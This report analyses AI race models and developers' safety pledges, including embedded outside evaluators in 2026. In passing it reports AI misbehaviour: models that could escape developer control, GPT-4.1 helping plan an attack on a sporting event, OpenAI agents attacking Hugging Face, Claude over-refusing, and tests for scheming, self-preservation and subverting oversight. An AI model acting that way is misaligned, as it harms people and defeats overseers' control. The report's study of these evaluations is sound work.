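With no lag, this comes to 0.345, below the 0.4 from pacing. It reaches 0.4 when the lag is about 0.61, so pacing can't hold if the lag is longer than that. At a hazard of 0.6, which is closer to the lower cutoff, the longest lag is only about 0.09. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, pacing can hold however long the lag is. Firms can therefore tolerate more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because cheating is then more dangerous for the cheat as well.

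The time units are arbitrary. If one unit is ten years, which makes the discount rate 30 per cent a year, the longest lag is about six years at a hazard of 0.9 and under a year at 0.6. These figures illustrate how much the longest lag can vary and are not suitable as disclosure deadlines.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could help by revealing a developer's progress before deployment. Shortening the lag before a rival sees that progress makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee it, since joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag. One developer can also achieve only so much by opening up first. By the logic of the model, if A lets B see its internal progress, A can no longer gain by cheating secretly. But B still can, so A has no more reason to trust B than before. Pacing holds only if A also sees B's progress soon enough.

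The assumption that an AI system is harmless until deployment is also doubtful. The system might escape its developer's control before any customer uses it, or help the developer build the next one faster. In either case, a hidden race would be more dangerous than the theoretical model implies.

### Trust and faster news

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, faced a question at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 about whether he would call for a pause if all his competitors were certain to join it. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and examine how quickly news travels and how far companies trust each other.

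In this earlier model, unlike the September one, a firm that stops can't start again, and the danger comes from developing the technology rather than having it, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. When a firm stops, its rival finds out after a random delay. If firms expect that delay to be long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, even in conditions where they would stop if they could observe each other perfectly.

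The paper then lets each firm suspect that the other is a type that will never stop. In this case, speeding up news can at first do harm. With the paper's parameters, suppose each firm thinks there is a 10.5 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news takes 2 units of time to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop together immediately, although racing forever is also an equilibrium. Such a small chance can be enough because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever.

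If the average delay falls to 1.25, stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. Each firm would rather race a little longer, check whether the other has stopped and only then stop itself, so neither stops. Once the delay is below about 0.9, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will find out and follow quickly, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium for two willing firms. A modest improvement in transparency can therefore give each developer a reason to wait for the other, and it takes a larger one to give it a reason to stop first.

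### When seeing a rival's progress raises the risk

Information has a much more negative effect in an older model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that the danger tends to increase when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities.

Each team in the model has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance that this AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

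The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | *e* = 1, μ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 42% |

When everybody's capability is public, the leader cuts safety just enough to stay ahead. At an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead (up to a maximum of 1), so a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team that knows nothing about anybody's capability can't tell whether cutting safety would change whether it wins, but it knows that doing so would make its own AI more dangerous.

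The second column shows that full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when enmity is low and skill counts for relatively little. A weak team that doesn't know its rival is far ahead may take risks it would otherwise see were pointless.

The older model's results conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's mainly because its teams choose their safety level only once. No team can offer to be careful for as long as its rival is, because the race is over before anybody can respond. A team can use information about its rival only to work out how much safety it needs to give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing their speeds, so they can also use the information to reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up.

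Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the race ends with a single winner, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls slightly behind loses some of its profits but stays in business. It can therefore risk finding out whether its rival will cooperate.

The better model therefore depends on whether developers expect one of them to win decisively, and how soon. If they expect to compete for many years, seeing each other's progress probably helps. If they think one of them is months away from an unbeatable lead, the same disclosure might make them speed up. What a developer discloses may matter as well. Evidence that it has kept to an agreed limit on training gives a rival a reason to do the same, whereas a rival that hears of a breakthrough mostly learns how far behind it is. In practice, it may be hard for a developer to provide that evidence without revealing something about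 its breakthroughs.

### More developers, and safety that somebody has to pay for

Fudenberg and Koh's main results are for two firms. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three or more AI labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. In the baseline, three racing labs each put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

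If one of the three cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three had made the same cut. The lone lab therefore achieves about 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. By the model's formula, its own chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1 per cent.

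When one lab holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize and the number of labs. The lab's restraint makes each rival more likely to win. If the prize is large, this gives the rival more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from further speed, so it slows down. If the prize is small, the rival speeds up. When one of *N* labs that start level holds back slightly, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the rest of a surviving lab's value. With two labs this threshold is 0, so the rival always slows at least slightly. The threshold rises to 3 for three labs and 15 for five, so with five labs the rivals could easily speed up.

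Gan probably understates how effective leadership could be, because each lab in the model chooses one level of research for the whole period. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, a lab can't slow down for a while, see what its rivals do and then change course. But having more developers would also make it harder for labs to slow down in response to each other, since one that refused could spoil the arrangement for all the others.

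Gan also models a more radical form of openness than letting rivals observe progress, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace that was best for them jointly. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors, as Gan acknowledges.

Another weakness of Fudenberg and Koh's model is that safety progress needs no funding, and the threshold rises at speed *g* whatever the firms do. In the model, a faster-rising threshold favours pacing because racing then offers less extra growth. In the example above, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 would lower the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, so a constant hazard of 0.6 would move from the middle range to the range where pacing is the only equilibrium. This suggests that a developer could encourage its rival to slow down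 by funding safety research, but the model does not include that option. If it did, each firm would be tempted to leave the funding to the other, as in Varian's shared pool.

In Gan's model, by contrast, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the resulting reduction in risk. The two results are compatible. Safety work makes pacing more attractive if it raises the speed at which development is safe, but weakens the reason to slow down if it only makes racing less deadly. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that a lower hazard favours racing.

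A slowdown might also slow progress on safety. If researchers need the newest AI systems to study the newest dangers, *g* would fall when the firms slowed down, and pacing would be worth less than the model implies.

Some of the model's other simplifications make cooperation look harder than it is. Development has no direct cost in the model, so a firm saves no money by slowing down, whereas a real developer would spend less on computing. The firms also consider only the profits they themselves would lose in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm to everyone else.

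However, the model assumes that both firms always know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how good their safeguards are. Each company could believe that it was pacing while the other was racing, and under the plans that sustain pacing in the model, both would then start to race.

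## Have rivals followed when one developer went first?

In the models, the author chooses how a rival responds. By late 2026, AI developers had made enough first moves on safety for researchers to examine how their rivals responded.

### A test for pull-along

Nobody can observe what rivals would have done if no developer had gone first, so evidence that one developer's move led others to follow has to be indirect. The follower must have acted after the first mover, and the evidence must rule out a common cause, such as a summit or a new law. The case is stronger if the follower's version contains details, such as a threshold or a piece of code, that the follower probably would not have come up with alone. The reasons companies give are weaker evidence, because first movers like to claim influence and followers have little to gain by admitting they were influenced.

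Suppose a rival has a 50 per cent chance of adopting a measure within a year if nobody goes first, and an 80 per cent chance if another developer does. Suppose also that a first move never puts a rival off. The pull is large, at 30 percentage points, but if the rival adopts the measure, the chance that it did so because of the first move is only 30 in 80, or 37.5 per cent. If the first move had instead raised the chance of adoption from 10 to 40 per cent, the pull would be the same, but the chance that it caused the adoption would be 75 per cent. A rival's adopting a measure after another developer is therefore weak evidence that it followed, unless there is also reason to think that it would otherwise have done nothing.

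### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped for this "race to the top" and takes credit for OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar frameworks "within a few months".

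| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its framework |
| October 2023 | Leading developers publish safety policies at the UK government's request, before its summit at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; days later, 16 companies sign the Seoul commitments |
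| February 2025 | The Seoul signatories' deadline for publishing frameworks arrives |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks |

OpenAI published its policy three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published eight months after, so the order fits Anthropic's account. But the idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, which introduced it in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The British government was also asking all the leading companies for their policies that autumn. In October, about five weeks after Anthropic published, OpenAI announced that a new team would write a policy of this kind. The short gap suggests that some of the planning came earlier, though Anthropic's example could still have affected what OpenAI wrote and how soon.

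The Seoul commitments look like a better explanation for the other nine companies. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. By March 2025, just after the commitments' deadline, METR counted twelve, including those Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published in February. The count was still twelve in December 2025. Companies simply following Anthropic's example would have had no particular reason to publish that February.

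Four companies later joined the 16 that first signed the commitments, but only 12 of the 20 have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not done so by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had instead summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. Most of the six are based outside the United States, where they may feel less pressure from Anthropic's example.

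Anthropic may still deserve some credit for the Seoul commitments. A government can more easily ask 16 companies for a document when three of them have already written one, and the document the companies agreed to publish was much like Anthropic's. If Anthropic did influence the commitments, its first move had most of its effect through governments, and a developer watching only its competitors would have missed that.

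### What the followers copied

METR recorded which of nine common elements each company's policy contains. Anthropic's has all nine. The table shows how many of the other 11 policies include each element.

| Element | Policies, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 11 |
| Internal or external oversight | 11 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 11 |
| Security against theft of the model | 10 |
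| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 8 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 8 |
| A schedule for testing | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capability | 6 |

Every company promised safeguards and oversight, but fewer adopted the parts that could force them to do something expensive. The policies of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds, so no test result automatically requires stronger protection. Cohere's policy is mostly about more familiar harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. METR counts it as a safety framework, but it has little of the mechanism that made Anthropic's policy distinctive.

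The table probably overstates how much the companies have in common, because it records only whether an element is present, not how strong it is. One company's condition for halting development may be much easier to avoid than another's. Anthropic itself dropped its commitment to pause when it rewrote its framework in February 2026.

Some details of the leading developers' frameworks are very similar. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covers models that could help "novice" actors, whom it defines as people with a basic relevant technical background. This resemblance is consistent with Williams and Freund's claim that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But the developers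 also consult some of the same biosecurity experts and read the same proposals from METR, so similar wording is weaker evidence of copying than it would be between companies that had no contact.

Frameworks have also spread into law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also call for frameworks, and Williams and Freund say that the companies' own policies served as a foundation for all three. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses but lets it choose them. The EU code goes further by calling for signatories to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached, so they have to plan ahead.

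Influencing the law is valuable to a first mover because a law can reach companies that would never have followed voluntarily. Once the law applies, though, researchers can't use the record to measure how much one company's example influences others, since a developer that publishes a framework in California after 2025 may just be obeying the law.

### Biological safeguards in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, stricter safeguards that no earlier Claude model had needed. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company turned them on as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require them, although it had not confirmed this. The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block material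 that could help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened its security against theft of the model and offered rewards for finding ways around the classifiers.

The safeguard classifiers need extra computing power, which Anthropic called moderate, and they sometimes block legitimate work. A rival without them could offer biologists a cheaper product that blocks less of their legitimate work.

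OpenAI made a similar decision about eight weeks later. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. This was the first OpenAI product with that classification, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". In August it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification.

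The case that OpenAI followed Anthropic is weaker when earlier events are included. OpenAI did act second, with similar safeguards and the same kind of reason for acting before the evidence was clear. But although Anthropic's researchers had described their classifiers in a paper early in 2025, OpenAI released its o3 model in April with a monitor that blocked risky requests about biology, a month before Anthropic activated its own protections. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said that early versions of its safeguards were already running on models such as o3, and that OpenAI expected future models to reach the High threshold. It explained all this by OpenAI's own framework and did not mention Anthropic.

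Whether OpenAI or Anthropic went first depends on whether the measure is the classifier, its use in a product or the formal decision to apply stricter rules. Both companies' models were getting better at biology at about the same time, and both companies had trouble interpreting the test results. Anthropic later said that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but that slower laboratory studies did not settle whether it was high. Two cautious companies in that position might well choose the same precaution independently.

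An indirect influence is more plausible. OpenAI was applying a framework it had first published three months after Anthropic's. If Anthropic's example affected that framework in 2023, it may have contributed to what OpenAI did in July 2025, when OpenAI had to act on the framework. Anthropic's May decision may also have made OpenAI's easier by showing that a company could announce that its model might be dangerous and still sell it. There is no direct evidence for this, and OpenAI's preparations were already well under way.

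### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind between laboratories. Anthropic's half appeared as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025).

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic |
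|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Flattering users, helping with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation, undermining oversight | Following the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, making false statements, scheming |
| Good result | o3 was often as good as Claude or better | Claude was best at handling conflicts between its system instructions and a user's requests |
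| Bad result | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | Claude refused as many as 70 per cent of questions in tests for false statements |

Anthropic used an automated auditor, a version of Claude that invented scenarios and talked to the model under test. For the misuse results, another Claude model scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones. This second model was not normally told which model it was scoring. For example, GPT-4.1 gave detailed help planning an attack on a sporting event after the auditor began by asking about "security planning". All the models from both companies except o3 flattered users to some degree.

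OpenAI found Claude less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best on scheming tests, while Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering. Neither company treated the results as a ranking. They knew their own models better, used tests they had designed for themselves and had switched off some safety filters that ordinary users encounter. Bowman and colleagues also had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

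The exchange shows that competitors can publish unflattering results about each other without the arrangement breaking down. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that in the same month Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools, after OpenAI's programmers allegedly used Claude to build new GPT models. But the exchange provides little evidence about whether rivals follow when one developer goes first. The two companies agreed to it beforehand, so neither had to expose its models and then wait to see whether the other would do the same.

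The two companies also limited their risk by testing models that were already on sale, through the same interface that customers use. Either company could have run many of these tests without the other's help. Cooperating gave them access with some filters removed and a chance to see the results before publication, which made misunderstandings less likely. Exchanging unreleased models would have been much riskier, because a bad result could then delay a launch. Developers discussed wider cross-testing in 2026, but the original exercise remained a pilot between two companies.

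### The information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025 also avoided making one company go first. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers on what they could share and which legal protections they needed. All the members then signed, so none had to share its secrets and hope the rest would follow.

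Two companies took smaller steps alone. Anthropic had published several ways of jailbreaking models, and OpenAI had published reports on how people were misusing its products. The Forum used these publications for trial briefings and helped to notify researchers at the other firms. This probably made the formal agreement easier to design, because the lawyers had real examples to work from. But it is only weak evidence that the publications caused the agreement, because the Forum already had a mandate to set up information sharing when it launched in July 2023.

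The Frontier Model Forum says its members have since used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets, as well as to share warnings. The guidance and datasets cover biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or dangerous purposes. Only members can use the exchange, which ought to give outsiders a reason to join.

Few rivals have followed so far. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum still had the same six members when Meserole testified in June 2026, more than a year after the agreement. In terms of the earlier tipping example, the cascade stopped after the founders brought in two more companies. The next companies may value the exchange less, or they may dislike other parts of membership. The planned trial with developers outside the Forum could help distinguish between these explanations. If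 outsiders take part readily without having to become members, the obstacle was probably membership.

### Tools that developers give away

The clearest evidence of one organisation using another's work comes from software. In May 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect, a free, open-source program for building and running tests on AI models. Anthropic built Petri on top of Inspect, and METR has moved its own tests to it.

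Petri clearly borrows from Inspect, since it needs Inspect to run. But Anthropic was already testing its models and would have continued with some other program, so Inspect changed how it tested more than whether it tested. Using the same software is still useful because two organisations can then repeat each other's tests, and OpenAI had concluded from the cross-testing exercise that more standard tools would make future rounds easier.

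Inspect also came from a government institute that sells no competing model. There is less evidence that rivals adopt a tool released by another developer. Petri's best-documented users are Anthropic, which released it, and the UK institute, which is not a rival developer. Rivals may be using Petri privately, since anyone can download it and nobody has to report using it. If they are, Petri could be improving safety even though outsiders would conclude that competitors had ignored it.

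When the first developer to act gives away a tool, its rivals can run it in private, ignore the results and drop it without breaking a promise. This helps the tool spread, but it also makes the number of users a poor guide to how many developers would delay a release because of the results.

### GPT-2, an early attempt at restraint

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it released only a version with 124 million parameters. It planned to release larger versions in stages while it and other researchers studied the risks. It also hoped the AI community would start to discuss when laboratories should hold back their work.

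The staged release did start that discussion, and at least one person followed OpenAI's example. Connor Leahy, then a student, said in June that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish his version, but decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI. But in August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, and in September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger language model, in full. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

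Restraint in publishing models is unusually fragile, because one group that publishes can undo everyone else's. If ten groups can build a model and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of withholding it, the chance that all ten do so is about 11 per cent. If eight withheld it and two published it, the model would be available to everyone, whereas a safety framework adopted by eight of ten companies would look like a success.

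The other groups also had little reason to think they were doing harm. Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and sharing models openly was normal in the field. They could tell from OpenAI's decision that it was worried, but they could not examine the full model to check whether the worry was justified. Each staged release let them examine more, but by then OpenAI was also withholding less.

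Leading developers later kept many of their largest models closed. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a paid online service. A company that charges for access to a model has a commercial reason not to give it away, so these decisions are not clear evidence that GPT-2 had a delayed influence.

### Which measures spread, and why

The measures that spread furthest let each follower decide how much to take on. A company can write a framework with weak thresholds or use a testing tool only when convenient. The parts of frameworks that could stop development spread less widely, and OpenAI's attempt to withhold GPT-2 did not establish a norm that others kept. The main exception is the biological safeguards, which two leading rivals adopted within weeks of each other despite substantial burdens. Both companies already had a policy that called for action and models approaching its limits.

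There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic influenced the content of later frameworks, and weaker evidence that it caused companies to adopt them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the most likely to have adopted theirs because Anthropic did, but counting all eleven later adopters as followers would credit Anthropic with much of what the Seoul summit did. For the biological safeguards, the evidence favours a common cause rather than one developer following another. The cross-testing exercise and the Forum's agreement are not evidence of whether rivals follow a first mover, because their participants arranged to start together.

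This record probably makes first moves look more effective than they are. People write about the frameworks because other companies adopted them, whereas a proposal that every rival ignored may have left no public trace. The decision to withhold GPT-2 is well known partly because the model was famous. A developer that judged its chances from the well-known cases alone would overestimate them and go first too often.

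A better test would begin before anyone knew the outcome. Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced in February 2026, offer such a test. Williams and Freund found that no other frontier developer at the time explained its decisions to proceed in the same structured way. Because SB 53 already requires some similar reporting, a rival's report would be evidence that it followed Anthropic's lead only where the report went beyond the law.

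## What came of the 2026 pledge to let outside evaluators inside?

Anthropic's September 2026 promise to host embedded evaluators comes closer to such a test. On the same day, OpenAI promised to match it. Neither company had published any terms by then, so each company's promise can be compared with what it then did.

### The three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for pacing. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. He proposed three steps:

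1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess how models are trained as well as the finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

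Anthropic committed only to the first step, hosting outside evaluators. The other two need partners by definition, and the second may also need an antitrust waiver. The first step is much less dangerous to take alone, because a developer that hosts evaluators doesn't lose customers to a faster rival, as it would if it slowed down alone.

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, this works only if rivals open up too, which may be why he also called on governments to require other developers to match the commitment.

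The promise may also have been marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, lists "marketing ploy" among the interpretations of the essay circulating at the time. As of 12 September, Anthropic had given up very little by making the promise, so by the logic of signalling it was weak evidence of the company's intentions, and the contracts would be better evidence.

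### How rivals reacted

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, which had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks. He also pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk named no policy.

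Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* quotes him telling a conference that a company shouldn't release a product unless it is confident the product is safe. On that view, each company is responsible for the safety of its own products, and companies have nothing to coordinate. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, which seriously set back the second step because it needed his government's help.

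The timing and content of Altman's pledge both suggest that he made it because of Anthropic's. Employee-level access for outsiders is a specific and rather unusual offer, and he made it within hours of Amodei. But OpenAI had already tried something similar. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each had a researcher inside OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes. OpenAI might well have invited more evaluators that autumn without Anthropic's pledge, but it seems much less likely that it would have promised them employee-level access.

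In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Once a few have named a practice, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in it. This is a plausible explanation of why rivals follow, and it differs from the economic models because rivals respond to losing staff and don't need to learn whether the practice works. But it is a chief executive's claim about his own company's influence, and he gives no figures. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary in the newsletter thezvi, adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about them.

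### Anthropic's terms

Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced its first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The two companies also have other business together. Accenture's AI subsidiary, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards and assess alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend). Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

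Anthropic announced the more important arrangement on 15 October, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

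METR's team still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. For the same reason, METR's other staff can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else. Any shared evaluator faces a tradeoff, because working with more developers lets it compare them better but gives each of them more to fear from a leak.

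Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had published its own proposal, which included private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. So the evaluators who negotiated the terms deserve some of the credit for how strong the first move was.

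Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR. The company is developing three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. In September, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture as a step towards its pledge, but in October it described that work as still at an early stage, with more limited access.

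A separate METR report, based on work that began before the pledge and was not part of it, shows how much redactions can matter. On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR used interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, but Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drove the speedup would expose commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster.

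That worry is reasonable, but the causes of the speedup are also what an outsider would most want to examine. Although readers did not see much of the evidence, METR still published its conclusion, which was embarrassing for a company that was calling for a slowdown and about to offer its shares to investors.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

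Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will ask whether OpenAI's models could work against their developers without anyone noticing. It will check four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR had proposed a much broader survey and had asked to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI says the agreed scope is narrower than that proposal. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement.

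Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A follow-on of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would include how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will share what it learns mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish some of it. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

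The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the summer pilot at OpenAI and with Apollo's agreement, which has the most detailed published terms of the four.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Two people, accompanied on site | Six people with office space | Six people |
| Duration | Three weeks | Ongoing, under the pledge | Four months |
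| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exclusions | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and approved staff |
| Redactions | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
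| Publication | A broad summary | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |

Unusually, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published, but it also makes it hard to use information that only insiders have.

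### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Critics say the pledge doesn't go far enough, and on access they are clearly right. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem privately would have good reason to keep quiet.

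OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. It is right about the lack of standards, and Anthropic said the same in September. But Altman had promised employee-level access, and a team that needs permission to talk to most of the staff doesn't have that in any ordinary sense.

The difference in what the evaluators examine may be even more important. Amodei's evaluators were supposed to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Mowshowitz observes that none of OpenAI's four assessments does this. They examine models and tests, and a company can have good tests and still ignore their results. Transluce's planned follow-on comes closest, since it would look at how results influence releases.

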